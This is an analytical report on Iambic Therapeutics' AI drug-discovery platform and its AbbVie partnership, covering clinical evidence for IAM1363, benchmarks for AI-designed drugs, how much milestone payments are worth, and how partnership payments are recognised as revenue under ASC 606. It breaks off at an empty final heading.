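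An error like this sets the work back by only a week, and that short delay may be the system's main advantage. A model that is often wrong can still be valuable if chemists can check its predictions quickly and use the results to improve it. Even a very accurate model would be less useful to a company that needed two months to make each batch.

Iambic's platform produces biochemical, metabolic and cellular data in a weekly cycle. Studies in rats or dogs fall outside that cycle because they need much more of each compound and take longer, and some forms of toxicity appear only after weeks of dosing. The cycle therefore speeds up optimisation much more than the animal safety work that follows.

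BioCentury's *Iambic* (2025) reports that the company has begun taking molecules from the start of chemistry to the clinic in two years. The same stretch, from first active compounds to the IND, takes about four and a half years by the averages Paul and colleagues published. If AbbVie's projects went as fast, each would save about two and a half years. But a few successful projects are a small sample, and a company is more likely to publicise its fast ones.

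### IAM1363 in patients

IAM1363 is the only drug from Iambic's platform that has reached patients. Many older HER2 pills cause rashes and diarrhoea because they also block EGFR, which healthy skin and gut need. If IAM1363 largely avoids EGFR, as pharmaphorum reports, doctors should be able to give enough of it to shut down HER2 with fewer of these side effects.

In 2025, Iambic presented early Phase 1 results that it described as showing activity and "a favorable safety profile" across several types of cancer, including tumours with HER2 mutations and tumours with the normal form of the gene. Iambic's description is encouraging, but judging the results requires knowing how many patients received each dose, how many had tumours that shrank by at least 30% (the usual definition of a response), how long the responses lasted, and how often doctors had to reduce the dose or stop treatment because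 of side effects.

Even good figures would leave some doubt, because early cancer trials like this one usually have no comparison group. Tumours seldom shrink much without treatment, so clear responses are fair evidence that a drug works, but they don't reliably show that it works better than its competitors. Iambic has also reported that, in laboratory models of lung cancer, IAM1363 had a stronger effect than zongertinib, a rival HER2 pill that US regulators approved in 2025. Such advantages often disappear in patients, and only a trial that compares the two drugs directly could show which works better.

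The planned registrational trial is a better sign, since Iambic would not want to spend so much of its money on a drug it thought was failing. Jazz's decision to help test IAM1363 with its antibody zanidatamab is a better sign too. That test is in patients whose breast cancer has already been treated with Enhertu, a powerful HER2 drug. These patients have few good options left, so a response rate that looks modest in other patients could be valuable to them.

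But none of the three versions of Enchant can have helped design IAM1363. Iambic finished training the first version in early 2024, about when the drug entered its first trial, and the chemists must have chosen the molecule well before then. NeuralPLexer, the automated laboratory and skilled chemists may all have contributed. IAM-C1 also predates Enchant, since Iambic was already calling it a drug candidate in 2023. The first drugs that chemists designed with Enchant from the beginning are probably still in the laboratory.

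### How other AI-designed drugs have done

Iambic has little clinical evidence of its own, but similar companies' results offer a comparison. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted results up to the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% of the drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, well above the historical industry average. In Phase 2, four of ten had succeeded. That rate is typical for the industry, but with so few drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

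The difference between the two phases makes sense. Software can help chemists design a drug that is safe and stays in the body long enough, which is often all it needs to pass Phase 1. In Phase 2, even a well-designed drug will fail if its target has little to do with the disease, and neither NeuralPLexer nor Enchant was built mainly to choose targets. The Phase 1 figure may also overstate how much the technology helps, because some of the drugs were modified versions of known medicines or acted on proven targets, so they were already less likely to fail.

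Individual drugs have had mixed results:

- Exscientia, a British company, and Sumitomo Dainippon used AI to design DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder in under a year. It entered trials in 2020, but Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1.
- Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on average at the highest dose and fell by 20 with a placebo. There were only about 18 patients in each group.
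- Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in two Phase 3 trials in 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so it is debatable whether it counts as an AI drug.

Zasocitinib is the most relevant to AbbVie because it is a small molecule for an immune disease that AbbVie's own drugs treat. It suggests that computer-aided design can produce a drug that works in large trials. But its target, the enzyme TYK2, was already proven, because another company had an approved drug that blocks it.

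Investors have mostly been unimpressed with AI drug discovery companies. *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* (Bell, 2026) reports that Exscientia's shares had lost about 80% of their value by the time it agreed to sell itself to Recursion Pharmaceuticals in 2024. Recursion listed at $18 a share and was trading below $4 in October 2026. Share prices are a crude measure of a technology, and most small drug companies lose money for years. Still, both companies had large computing operations and well-known partners, and promised to make drug discovery faster.

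Iambic argues that it will be different because it has combined AI with fast chemistry and already has a drug that works in patients. BioCentury says the company aims to prove that this approach can shorten the path to an IND and solve problems that traditional methods can't. This argument has some merit, but Exscientia also had drugs in trials and big partners when it went public. Iambic will need good results from a larger trial to show that it is different.

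### From cancer to immunology and neuroscience

AbbVie wants drugs in three areas, and Iambic has clinical evidence in only one of them. Some of the technology should transfer easily, because solubility and breakdown by the liver depend on the molecule, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Enchant's results on these properties are therefore relevant to all three areas, and they are the strongest reason to expect the model to help AbbVie's chemists.

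Predictions of binding are less certain to transfer. HER2, CDK2 and CDK4 are all kinases, as are the proteins in Enchant's best-documented test of potency. Kinases are also drug targets in immunology, where AbbVie's Rinvoq blocks one called JAK1. But many neuroscience drugs, including AbbVie's Vraylar, Ubrelvy and Qulipta, act on receptors in the cell membrane. Researchers have fewer measured structures of these receptors to train models on, although Qiao and colleagues included some in their 2022 work on NeuralPLexer.

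Drugs for immune diseases also need to be safer than cancer drugs. A patient with advanced cancer may accept serious side effects for a few extra months of life, but someone with psoriasis may take a pill for decades. Rinvoq's US label warns of serious infections, heart problems, blood clots and cancer. A drug that blocked its target more precisely might avoid some of these. Iambic has worked on a similar problem with IAM1363, which it had to design to block one protein but not another very similar one. But Phase 1 trials like IAM1363's are too short and too small to reveal rare side effects or show that Iambic's drugs would be safe over many years.

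Neuroscience is the hardest of the three. IAM1363's ability to enter the brain is encouraging, but tumours often damage the barrier around them and let drugs in more easily, so shrinking a brain tumour is weaker evidence than reaching healthy brain tissue. Good targets are also harder to choose, because animals are poor models of psychiatric illness. AbbVie experienced this after buying Cerevel Therapeutics for about $8.7 billion in 2024, largely for its schizophrenia pill emraclidine. The pill enters the brain and patients tolerated it well, but it failed to beat a placebo in two Phase 2 trials later that year. Better predictions of solubility, clearance or binding would probably not have changed those results.

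## When milestones are paid and what they are worth

AbbVie and Iambic have not said which events will trigger milestone payments, but most discovery contracts list similar events. Disclosures by AbbVie and its other partners show roughly how large the payments are and how long a partner waits for them.

### The usual triggers

Contracts define each milestone precisely, because a vague definition could lead to a dispute over millions of dollars. The start of Phase 1, for example, usually means the day the first person receives a dose, regardless of when the company announces the trial.

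Some contracts pay first for research milestones, such as finding the first active compounds. The next payment normally comes when the drugmaker accepts a development candidate, and another may follow when the investigational new drug application (IND) clears. The Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to object to an IND. If it doesn't, the company may begin the trial without formal approval.

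Later payments tend to come due at the start of each trial phase, so a drug that never starts Phase 3 because of poor Phase 2 results brings no further payments. Approvals in the United States, Europe and Japan often trigger separate payments. The drugmaker also owes one-off sales milestones, on top of royalties, the first time a year's net sales pass a threshold, such as $500 million.

The two sides can also combine events in one milestone. Pinching (2026), in *Nxera partner gains acceptance for NBI‑1117567*, describes a $10 million payment that Neurocrine Biosciences owed its partner Nxera once US regulators accepted an IND for a Phase 2 study of the drug, a pill meant to improve thinking in people with Alzheimer's disease.

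The table applies the average durations from Paul and colleagues to a project that started from a new target on the day AbbVie and Iambic announced their deal.

| Event | Years from the start | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First active compounds | 1.0 | September 2027 |
| Development candidate | 4.5 | March 2031 |
| IND, with Phase 1 starting soon afterwards | 5.5 | March 2032 |
| Start of Phase 2 | 7.0 | September 2033 |
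| Start of Phase 3 | 9.5 | March 2036 |
| Approval and launch | 13.5 | March 2040 |
| Sales thresholds | Later still | 2040s |

By September 2029, three years after signing, an average project would have earned only research milestones, if the contract includes any. A faster project might also have produced a development candidate. At Iambic's reported pace of two years from the start of chemistry to the clinic, a project that spent one year finding its first active compounds would reach Phase 1 after about three years, or sooner if AbbVie's chemists already had compounds for the target. A Phase 2 payment within three years is very unlikely, and approval is impossible.

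Neither company had reported a milestone payment under the deal by early December 2026. The deal was only eleven weeks old, so the lack of a reported payment is not evidence of how the work is going.

### What AbbVie has paid other partners

EvolveImmune Therapeutics is a useful case because both its original deal terms and a later payment are public. It designs T-cell engagers, antibodies that attach to both a tumour cell and a T cell, an immune cell that can kill the tumour cell. EvolveImmune's engagers also give the T cell a second activating signal, which should keep it attacking for longer.

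AbbVie signed an agreement with EvolveImmune Therapeutics in October 2024 covering several cancer targets, with an option to license the resulting drugs. EvolveImmune would receive $65 million in upfront fees and equity investment, and could earn up to $1.4 billion in option fees and milestones, plus tiered royalties (AbbVie and EvolveImmune Therapeutics, 2024). The companies did not say how much of the $65 million was a fee and how much paid for shares in EvolveImmune.

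Eighteen months later, in April, EvolveImmune Therapeutics (2026) announced that it had chosen the collaboration's first development candidate, a molecule against a solid tumour target, and that AbbVie owed it $18 million as a result. Work on other targets was continuing. Adding the $18 million to the original $65 million gives $83 million, or 5.7% of the headline value. The original $65 million, nearly four-fifths of that total, did not depend on success.

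Eighteen months is much shorter than the four and a half years in the table. EvolveImmune had a head start because it was already preparing to test its own T-cell engagers in people when it signed.

AbbVie's 2022 agreement with Nxera is closer to Iambic's work. It covers neurological diseases, and Nxera mainly designs small molecules that act on receptors in the cell membrane. Nxera Pharma (2026) reported four milestones worth $40 million in total under the deal, in June 2024, September 2025, April 2026 and June 2026. Nxera can still earn up to $1.2 billion, plus royalties.

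The payments that Nxera has explained were all for early research. Business Weekly's *Nxera Pharma clinches $10m milestone payment from AbbVie* links the first to the delivery of stabilised versions of several target receptors, which chemists need before they can design molecules to fit them. The fourth was for hits against one target, almost four years into the collaboration. Other targets may be further along, but that wait is a better guide for Iambic than EvolveImmune's 18 months. Nxera's payments also show that AbbVie will sometimes pay $10 million for early research results. If Iambic negotiated similar terms, it could receive its first milestone payment in 2027 or 2028. It will probably wait longer if that payment depends on a development candidate.

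AbbVie made an earlier AI deal with BigHat Biosciences, a Californian company, in December 2023. Endpoints News' *AbbVie’s new AI deal; Roche's PhIII win in breast cancer* reported that it included $30 million upfront. BigHat pairs machine learning with an automated laboratory, much as Iambic does, but it designs antibodies. It could earn up to $325 million more in research and development milestones, plus sales milestones.

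The later deals have larger headline values. Disco's antibodies should act only on cells that carry both of their targets, which would spare more healthy tissue. Disco gets $40 million upfront, according to *DISCO Pharmaceuticals und AbbVie schließen sich bei AND-gesteuerten bispezifischen Krebstherapien zusammen*. Osborne (2025) gives the terms for Xilio Therapeutics, another developer of cancer drugs that recruit T cells, in *Abbvie engaged again, vows $2.1B-plus in Xilio T cell pact*. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with ''Abbvie Inc.''* includes the terms for two pain drugs that AbbVie licensed from China's Haisco Pharmaceutical. The last column of the table shows how much of each headline value AbbVie committed at the start.

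| Partner | Date | Type of deal | Upfront | Possible later payments | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveImmune | October 2024 | Discovery, antibodies | $65m, including shares | $1.4bn | 4.4% |
| Xilio | February 2025 | Discovery, biological drugs | $52m, including $10m of shares | About $2.1bn | 2.4% |
| Haisco | April 2026 | Licence, small molecules | $30m | $715m | 4.0% |
| Nxera | November 2026 | Licence, small molecule | $100m | $1.37bn | 6.8% |
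| Disco | November 2026 | Discovery, antibodies | $40m | $2.5bn | 1.6% |

Across the five deals, AbbVie committed $287 million of a possible $8.4 billion, or about 3.4%. The upfront payment varies much less than the headline value, ranging from $30 million to $65 million in the three discovery deals in the table and the BigHat deal. An upfront payment to Iambic in that range would be unsurprising, although companies may be more willing to publish large figures than small ones.

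### From antibodies to small molecules

Most of these partners make biological drugs, but the same payment schedule should apply to Iambic. A small molecule also needs a development candidate, an IND and three phases of trials, and AbbVie has the same reason to pay most of the money late. The payments should also be broadly similar in size, because they depend mainly on how much AbbVie thinks a successful drug could earn.

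The timing applies less well to small molecules. Researchers can often find a tightly binding antibody by immunising animals or searching a large antibody library. A small molecule has to meet more requirements at once, so optimisation tends to take longer. After the candidate is chosen, the small molecule may catch up, since chemists can make it without first engineering living cells to produce it.

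Small molecules also fail more often in trials. In its widely used report *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US industry group, found that 7.5% of small molecules entering Phase 1 eventually reached approval, compared with 12.1% of monoclonal antibodies, the standard type of antibody drug.

Even after approval, a sales milestone may be worth less on a pill than on a biological drug. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 as passed, negotiated Medicare prices can apply to a small molecule nine years after approval, but to a biological drug only after thirteen. BioWorld reports that in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear challenges to the law from six drugmakers. Pills also lose sales to cheap copies faster than antibodies do, as Humira's relatively slow decline suggests. A small molecule therefore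 has fewer years of strong sales in which to pass a high sales threshold.

### A worked example

To see what a set of milestones is worth, multiply each payment by the chance of reaching it and add up the results:

expected value = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*m*ₙ

Here *m* is a milestone payment and *p* is the probability, at signing, that the project reaches that milestone. Each *p* is the previous *p* multiplied by the success rate of the stage between the two milestones.

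Suppose a contract covers one target and pays $5 million for a development candidate, $10 million at the start of Phase 1, $15 million at the start of Phase 2, $30 million at the start of Phase 3 and $100 million on approval. These payments are invented, but the clinical success rates are the industry group's averages for 2011 to 2020. Suppose also that half of all projects produce a candidate and that 70% of candidates enter Phase 1, which is close to the averages in Paul and colleagues' paper, which work out at 51% and 69%.

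| Event | Payment | Success rate since the previous event | Chance at signing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development candidate | $5m | 50% (assumed) | 50% | $2.5m |
| Phase 1 starts | $10m | 70% (assumed) | 35% | $3.5m |
| Phase 2 starts | $15m | 52.0% | 18.2% | $2.7m |
| Phase 3 starts | $30m | 28.9% | 5.3% | $1.6m |
| Approval | $100m | 52.4% | 2.8% | $2.8m |
| Total | $160m | | | $13.1m |

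The 52.4% is the chance of success in Phase 3 (57.8%) multiplied by the chance of regulatory approval (90.6%). The contract's headline value is $160 million, and its expected value is $13.1 million, about 8% of the headline figure.

Success rates have fallen since. The data company Norstella, in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* (2024), put them at 47% for Phase 1, 28% for Phase 2, 55% for Phase 3 and 92% for regulatory approval. At those rates, the same contract is worth $12.2 million. The expected value changes little because almost half of it comes from the first two payments, which the partner receives before any trial results.

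Payments would vary widely around the average. At the 2011 to 2020 rates, half of such projects would pay nothing and another 15% would pay only the $5 million for a candidate. About 17% would stop at $15 million and 13% at $30 million. Roughly one in 36 would pay the full $160 million.

Waiting reduces the value further, because money that arrives in 2040 is worth less than money today. If investors want a return of 10% a year, $100 million due in 13.5 years is worth about $28 million now, even if it is certain to arrive. Discounting every payment at that rate, using the average durations given earlier, cuts the contract's value from $13.1 million to $6.5 million.

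Headline values can grow so large because approval payments add little to the average cost of a deal. Raising the candidate payment by $5 million would cost AbbVie $2.5 million on average. For the same average cost, it could add about $91 million to the approval payment, or more than $200 million if future payments are discounted, which would look far more impressive in a press release. A small company that needs cash should usually prefer the extra $5 million in the candidate payment.

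The chance of approval also varies by disease. In the industry group's figures, the chance from the start of Phase 1 was 10.7% for autoimmune diseases, 7.3% for psychiatry, 5.9% for neurology and 5.3% for oncology. If the terms were the same, the approval payment on an immunology project would therefore be worth about twice as much as on a cancer project. Iambic's experience is mostly in cancer, which has the lowest of these four rates.

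If AbbVie chose one target in each of the three disease areas, and all three had the average odds in the table, Iambic could expect $39 million before discounting. The chance of at least one candidate would be 88%, and the chance of at least one approval would be 8%. These two percentages assume that the projects are independent. If Enchant has a weakness that affects all three, they will tend to fail together.

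### What better predictions would change

Iambic's case to AbbVie is that its models improve these odds. The next table shows the effect of raising one success rate at a time, then all three together. The improved clinical rates, 80% for Phase 1 and 40% for Phase 2, come from Jayatunga and colleagues' count of AI-discovered drugs. The Phase 1 rate is the bottom of their range, and the Phase 2 rate is based on only ten drugs.

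| Change | Chance of approval | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | $13.1m |
| Chance of a candidate rises from 50% to 70% | 3.9% | $18.3m |
| Phase 1 success rises from 52% to 80% | 4.2% | $16.9m |
| Phase 2 success rises from 28.9% to 40% | 3.8% | $14.7m |
| All three | 8.2% | $27.2m |

All three improvements together would double the value of the milestones and triple the chance of an approved drug, but more than nine in ten projects would still never reach the market.

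Iambic would gain most from a better chance of finding a candidate, because every payment depends on finding one. Enchant seems most likely to help with this step. It could also raise the Phase 1 success rate, but probably not the Phase 2 rate, which depends more on the choice of target.

The two companies would not benefit equally. Suppose the models raised the chance of producing a candidate to 70%, but the extra candidates were well-made molecules aimed at poor targets, so the Phase 2 success rate fell to 20%. The milestones would still be worth $16.4 million to Iambic, a quarter more than before. AbbVie would start 40% more Phase 2 trials and get slightly fewer approved drugs. That gives AbbVie a good reason to keep control of choosing targets and accepting candidates.

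Greater speed has a smaller effect. If every payment arrived two and a half years sooner, the discounted value would rise from $6.5 million to about $8.2 million. AbbVie would gain more, because each extra year of sales before the patents expire could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much of a headline value drugmakers pay

No complete count of milestone payments exists, because most of the contracts are confidential and companies are more likely to announce a payment than a cancelled project. The partial figures suggest that companies never pay most of a typical deal's headline value.

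AbCellera, a Canadian company that discovers antibodies for other drugmakers, is one of the few to publish a running total of its projects. By the third quarter of 2025, it had started 103 partner projects that could earn it later payments such as milestones or royalties. AbCellera and its partners had taken 18 molecules into human trials, or about 17% as many. The comparison is rough, since some of the 18 may have come from outside those projects and many of the 103 were still too young to have reached a trial. Still, it suggests that the worked example could be generous in assuming that 35% of projects reach Phase 1. If the chance of finding a candidate were 25%, 17.5% of projects would reach Phase 1, and the expected value would halve to about $6.5 million before discounting.

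Sales milestones widen the gap between headline value and expected value. Suppose the example contract also included $500 million for passing high sales thresholds, and one approved drug in four passed them all. The headline value would rise from $160 million to $660 million, while the expected value would rise by only about $3.4 million, to $16.5 million, or 2.5% of the new headline value.

Nxera has collected every near-term research milestone in its 2022 deal with AbbVie, so the small early milestones do get paid. The $40 million it has collected is about 3% of the $1.24 billion in possible milestones and option fees. The rest depends on option decisions and on development and sales that are years away.

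Many deals end before reaching that stage. AbbVie paid Voyager Therapeutics $69 million upfront in 2018 and $65 million in 2019 to develop gene therapies that would make antibodies against Parkinson's and Alzheimer's proteins inside the brain. Voyager could have received about $2 billion in later payments. AbbVie ended both agreements in August 2020, before either had produced a drug for human trials, and Voyager kept the upfront money.

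AI companies have also had collaborations end early. In January 2020, Bayer and Exscientia agreed to look for small molecules for heart disease and cancer in a deal worth up to €240 million, and they ended the collaboration the following year. An option deal can end even more quietly, because the drugmaker only has to let the option expire.

A drug can also fail after AbbVie has chosen it. AbbVie paid Morphic Therapeutic $100 million in 2018 to work on pills for fibrosis, a scarring of the organs, and another $20 million in 2020 to license the first project. Morphic's chemists designed their molecules with physics-based software, which makes this deal one of the closest parallels to Iambic's. Animal studies raised a safety concern, and the collaboration had ended by 2022. Morphic had kept a separate pill for bowel disease, and Eli Lilly bought the company in 2024 for about $3.2 billion, mainly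 for that pill.

Occasionally a partner earns more than the original contract offered. In August 2025, AbbVie agreed to buy an experimental depression drug from Gilgamesh Pharmaceuticals, an existing partner, for up to $1.2 billion. BioWorld counted it as the pair's second deal worth more than $1 billion. Iambic could benefit similarly if AbbVie's scientists wanted one of Iambic's own drugs after working with the company for a few years.

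## How partnership money reaches Iambic's accounts

Iambic can make money by developing its own cancer drugs, which it could eventually sell or license to a larger company, and by using its models and laboratory to find drugs for partners such as AbbVie. The partnerships can bring in cash many years before regulators approve a drug. But Iambic often receives the cash in one year and records the revenue in another, so its revenue alone could give a misleading picture of how a partnership is going.

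### Its own drugs and its partners' drugs

IAM1363, IAM217 and IAM-C1 earn nothing yet, and Iambic pays for their development. If one of them reached the market and Iambic sold it directly, Iambic would keep the whole profit. Suppose a drug had annual sales of $1 billion and cost $500 million to make and sell. Iambic would earn $500 million a year if it sold the drug itself, but only $60 million if it had found the drug for a partner that paid a 6% royalty. To sell a drug itself, Iambic would first have to pay for Phase 3 trials and hire a sales force, which few companies of its size can afford.

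Many small companies therefore license a drug partway through development. They can usually charge more than for a research project because the molecule already exists, as AbbVie's $100 million upfront payment to Nxera suggests. The Pharma Letter says Iambic also develops selected drugs jointly with partners. In such deals, the smaller company usually pays part of the trial costs and gets a share of the profit instead of a royalty. AbbVie and Iambic have not announced a joint development deal.

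The usual argument for combining the two businesses is that partners' money keeps the company going while its own drugs mature. In these partnerships, the drugmaker usually holds the option on whatever the search finds, and Iambic keeps only a claim to milestones and royalties. Nexithon Technologies' *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026), an article on an investment firm's blog, is therefore only partly right that a partner funding the search absorbs much of the cost while Iambic keeps an option on the results. Unlike Takeda, AbbVie may not pay the research costs.

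### What each partner supplies and pays

pharmaphorum lists six partners. The table shows what Iambic gives each of them and what it gets in return.

| Partner | Date | What Iambic supplies | What Iambic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbbVie | September 2026 | A search for small molecules in three disease areas, using Enchant v3 | Upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties |
| Takeda | February 2026 | A search for small molecules, and access to NeuralPLexer | Upfront, research-cost and technology-access payments; success-based payments that could exceed $1.7bn; royalties |
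| Bayer | 2026 | Discovery work | Probably cash in stages |
| Lundbeck | September 2024 | A search for a small molecule to treat migraine | Probably cash in stages |
| Revolution Medicines | 2025 | Access to NeuralPLexer | Access to proprietary data |
| Jazz | 2025 | IAM1363, for a combination trial | Free supply of Jazz's antibody zanidatamab |

Takeda's contract looks the best of these for a company that needs steady income, because three kinds of payment don't depend on success. Takeda owes research-cost payments for as long as Iambic's scientists work on its projects, and access payments for the use of the software. AbbVie's single upfront payment could still exceed everything Takeda has guaranteed, but it would have to cover several years of research.

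Iambic describes its agreement with Jazz as a research collaboration and drug supply agreement. The free zanidatamab brings in no revenue, but it does save money, because a company that tests its drug in combination with another company's may otherwise have to buy the other drug at the market price for every patient in the trial. Nexithon Technologies is therefore too generous when it calls all six agreements discovery partnerships and says that they bring in near-term revenue.

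The swap with Revolution Medicines, in which Iambic gives access to NeuralPLexer in return for data, could add revenue without adding cash. Accountants can treat the data as payment in kind and estimate its value. If they valued it at $3 million, for example, Iambic might report up to $3 million of revenue. The data might well improve Iambic's models.

That leaves four partners likely to pay cash: AbbVie, Takeda, Bayer and Lundbeck. The Lundbeck project is probably the smallest, since BioWorld describes it as a search for one drug for one disease.

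### How much of Iambic's spending partners cover

The prospectus Iambic filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public includes accounts showing its revenue, net loss and cash. Press reports of the listing focused on the share sale and mostly left these figures out. The amounts investors have put in give a rough idea of the scale.

Before its listing, Iambic could spend only what it got from investors, partners and smaller sources such as interest. Wu reports that private investors put in $462 million, so Iambic's spending cannot have exceeded its other income by much more than that, or an average of $66 million a year over seven years. The yearly gap is probably well above that average now, because Iambic has one drug in trials, two more close to trials, and larger AI models to train.

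Iambic has also relied on investors, raising over $100 million from them in November 2025. *Iambic Therapeutics, Inc* (2026), a summary of a US securities filing, records a private share sale that began in April 2026 and had raised $27.8 million of a planned $50 million from seven investors. With the $150 million from the listing, investors put in about $278 million in less than a year. Some of this was for larger trials that had not yet started, but Iambic raised so much that its partners probably cover less than half of its spending.

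Similar companies' results suggest the same. The table roughly estimates each company's costs as revenue plus net loss, ignoring items such as interest.

| Company | Revenue, 2024 | Net loss, 2024 | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger | $207.5m | $187.1m | 53% |
| AbCellera | $28.8m | $162.9m | 15% |
| Recursion | $58.8m | $463.7m | 11% |
| Absci | $4.5m | $103.1m | 4% |

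Schrödinger is the exception because it mainly sells software subscriptions to drugmakers, which brought in about $180 million. Iambic is more likely to resemble the other three, which mostly relied on research partnerships, as Iambic does, and also spent heavily on their own drugs.

AbbVie's upfront payment might add noticeably to Iambic's revenue but still cover only a small part of its spending. Upfront payments in AbbVie's other recent discovery deals ranged from $30 million to $65 million. Spread evenly over four years of research, a payment in that range would add between $7.5 million and $16 million of revenue a year. That would cover 8% to 16% of Iambic's spending if it spent $100 million a year.

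### When a payment becomes revenue

Under the US accounting standard ASC 606, a company records revenue as it delivers what it promised to a customer, regardless of when the customer pays. If the customer pays before the work is complete, the company records the money for the unfinished work as deferred revenue on its balance sheet.

Iambic must first list what it promised. Its promises to Takeda include at least research on Takeda's projects and access to NeuralPLexer. Arendt, Takeda's head of research, also distinguished the two when Iambic announced the deal, saying that Takeda would have access to the computational platform "while we work with their team".

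It then has to decide whether each promise stands apart from the others. A promise does so if it meets two conditions:

- The customer could benefit from it alone, or together with things that it already has or can easily buy.
- It is not so closely tied to the other promises that the customer is really buying one combined product.

Takeda can use NeuralPLexer in research that doesn't involve Iambic's scientists, so access to the model is probably a separate promise. A licence to molecules that Iambic has yet to find would be of no use to AbbVie until Iambic had done the research, so accountants would normally treat the licence and the research as one promise.

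The decision affects when the company reports revenue. If it licenses an existing molecule and has no more work to do on it, it can report the upfront payment as revenue as soon as the customer is able to use the licence. It reports research revenue as its scientists do the work. If AbbVie paid $100 million for an existing molecule, the seller might report all of it in one quarter, but it would report the same payment for four years of research over those four years.

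Software can fall into either group. If Takeda received its own copy of NeuralPLexer, Iambic could probably count most of the fee at the start. If Takeda's scientists could only use the model on Iambic's servers, Iambic would be providing a continuing service, so it would spread the fee over the access period.

When one payment covers separate promises, the company divides it in proportion to what each would cost if sold alone. Suppose a partner paid $30 million for software access that normally costs $10 million and research that normally costs $50 million. The software accounts for one-sixth of the total normal price, so the company would assign $5 million of the payment to the software and $25 million to the research. Few companies sell custom research at a published price, so estimating what it would cost alone takes a good deal of judgement.

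If AbbVie had an option to add another target later at a discount, part of its upfront payment would be for that option. Iambic would keep that part as deferred revenue until AbbVie used the option or let it expire.

### Uncertain payments and royalties

Milestone payments are uncertain at signing. A company may include such a payment in its revenue calculation only if it is probable that no significant amount of revenue will have to be reversed later. Accountants usually take "probable" to mean a likelihood of about 75% or higher. A payment that depends on finding a development candidate, with perhaps a 50% chance, would not qualify at the start. Companies normally leave out payments for regulatory approval until the regulator has decided, however promising the drug looks.

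The announced success-based payments of more than $1.7 billion from Takeda would therefore have added little or nothing to Iambic's revenue on the day of signing.

How quickly Iambic can count a milestone payment as revenue depends on how much of its work remains. If Iambic met a milestone halfway through the research, it would count half of the payment immediately and the rest as it completed the work. A payment for the start of Phase 3 might arrive years after Iambic's scientists had finished, and Iambic could count all of it at once. Iambic's largest milestones would therefore cause the sharpest jumps in its revenue.

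Under a separate rule for royalties, Iambic can't count a royalty on a licensed drug as revenue until the partner has sold the drug, even if the drug has regulatory approval and sales look almost certain. Milestones tied to annual sales follow the same rule. This keeps revenue from rising and falling because of changes in a forecast. Without the rule, a company could forecast 15 years of sales and count some of the royalties early, but it would have to revise the forecast every quarter as competitors, prices and patents changed.

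A partner may buy shares in a company as well as pay it for research. If AbbVie bought Iambic shares at the market price, Iambic would record an investment and no revenue. If AbbVie paid well above the market price as part of the collaboration, Iambic would normally treat the excess as payment for the research. Totals that combine fees and equity investment, such as the $65 million EvolveImmune received, can therefore overstate the revenue a partnership will produce.

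Companies also differ in how they record research costs that a partner repays. Suppose Takeda paid Iambic $10 million for work that cost $10 million. If Iambic treated Takeda as a customer, it would report $10 million of revenue and $10 million of spending. Some companies that share the work and risk with a partner instead subtract the repayment from their research spending. The net loss is the same either way, but the second method lowers both reported revenue and reported spending by $10 million.

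### An invented four-year contract

Suppose AbbVie paid Iambic $30 million upfront for research that Iambic expected to cost $60 million, and didn't pay the research costs separately. These figures are invented. Iambic measures its progress by the share of the expected cost it has spent, which is a common method.

In year 1, Iambic spends $12 million. It has done 20% of the work, so it counts 20% of the $30 million, or $6 million, as revenue. The other $24 million is deferred revenue.

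In year 2, Iambic spends another $18 million, which brings the total to $30 million, half of the expected cost. It also meets a $5 million milestone that it had left out of its calculations as too uncertain, which raises the contract price to $35 million. Half of that is $17.5 million. Iambic has already counted $6 million, so its revenue for year 2 is $11.5 million.

Of that $11.5 million, $9 million comes from the upfront payment and $2.5 million from the milestone. The $2.5 million includes $1 million for work that Iambic did in year 1, when it could not yet count the milestone. The table continues the example to the end of the research, with no further milestones.

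| Year | Spending | Work done by year end | Cash received | Revenue | Deferred revenue at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12m | 20% | $30m | $6m | $24m |
| 2 | $18m | 50% | $5m | $11.5m | $17.5m |
| 3 | $15m | 75% | $0 | $8.75m | $8.75m |
| 4 | $15m | 100% | $0 | $8.75m | $0 |
| Total | $60m | | $35m | $35m | |

Revenue and cash both total $35 million over the four years, but the yearly amounts differ widely. Iambic receives $30 million in year 1 but reports only $6 million of revenue that year. In years 3 and 4, it reports a combined $17.5 million of revenue and receives no cash.

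A reader can estimate the cash from the published accounts:

cash received ≈ revenue + increase in deferred revenue

In year 2, deferred revenue fell by $6.5 million, so the formula gives $11.5 million − $6.5 million = $5 million, which is the milestone payment. In practice, the calculation must also subtract any increase in the amount partners owe.

Deferred revenue is a liability on the balance sheet because Iambic still owes research, although it would not normally have to return the money. Companies split deferred revenue into a current part, which they expect to count as revenue within 12 months, and a long-term part. At the end of year 1, Iambic would expect to do 30% of the total work in the following year, so $9 million of the $24 million would be current and $15 million long-term.

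Deferred revenue also doesn't show how much cash remains. Unless the contract restricted how the money was used, Iambic could spend the whole $30 million on its own cancer trials in the first year and still report $24 million of deferred revenue. It would then need other money to do the research it owed AbbVie. Before treating deferred revenue as a sign of strength, investors should therefore compare it with the company's cash.

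The AbbVie contract probably affected Iambic's deferred revenue before its revenue. If the contract took effect when the companies announced it, the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 included only the first few days of work. Iambic would then record almost none of the upfront payment as revenue for that quarter, but nearly all of it could be in deferred revenue if AbbVie paid promptly. A large increase in deferred revenue since the end of June would help indicate the size of the payment, though money from other partners could explain part of the increase.

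### When revenue moves and cash does not

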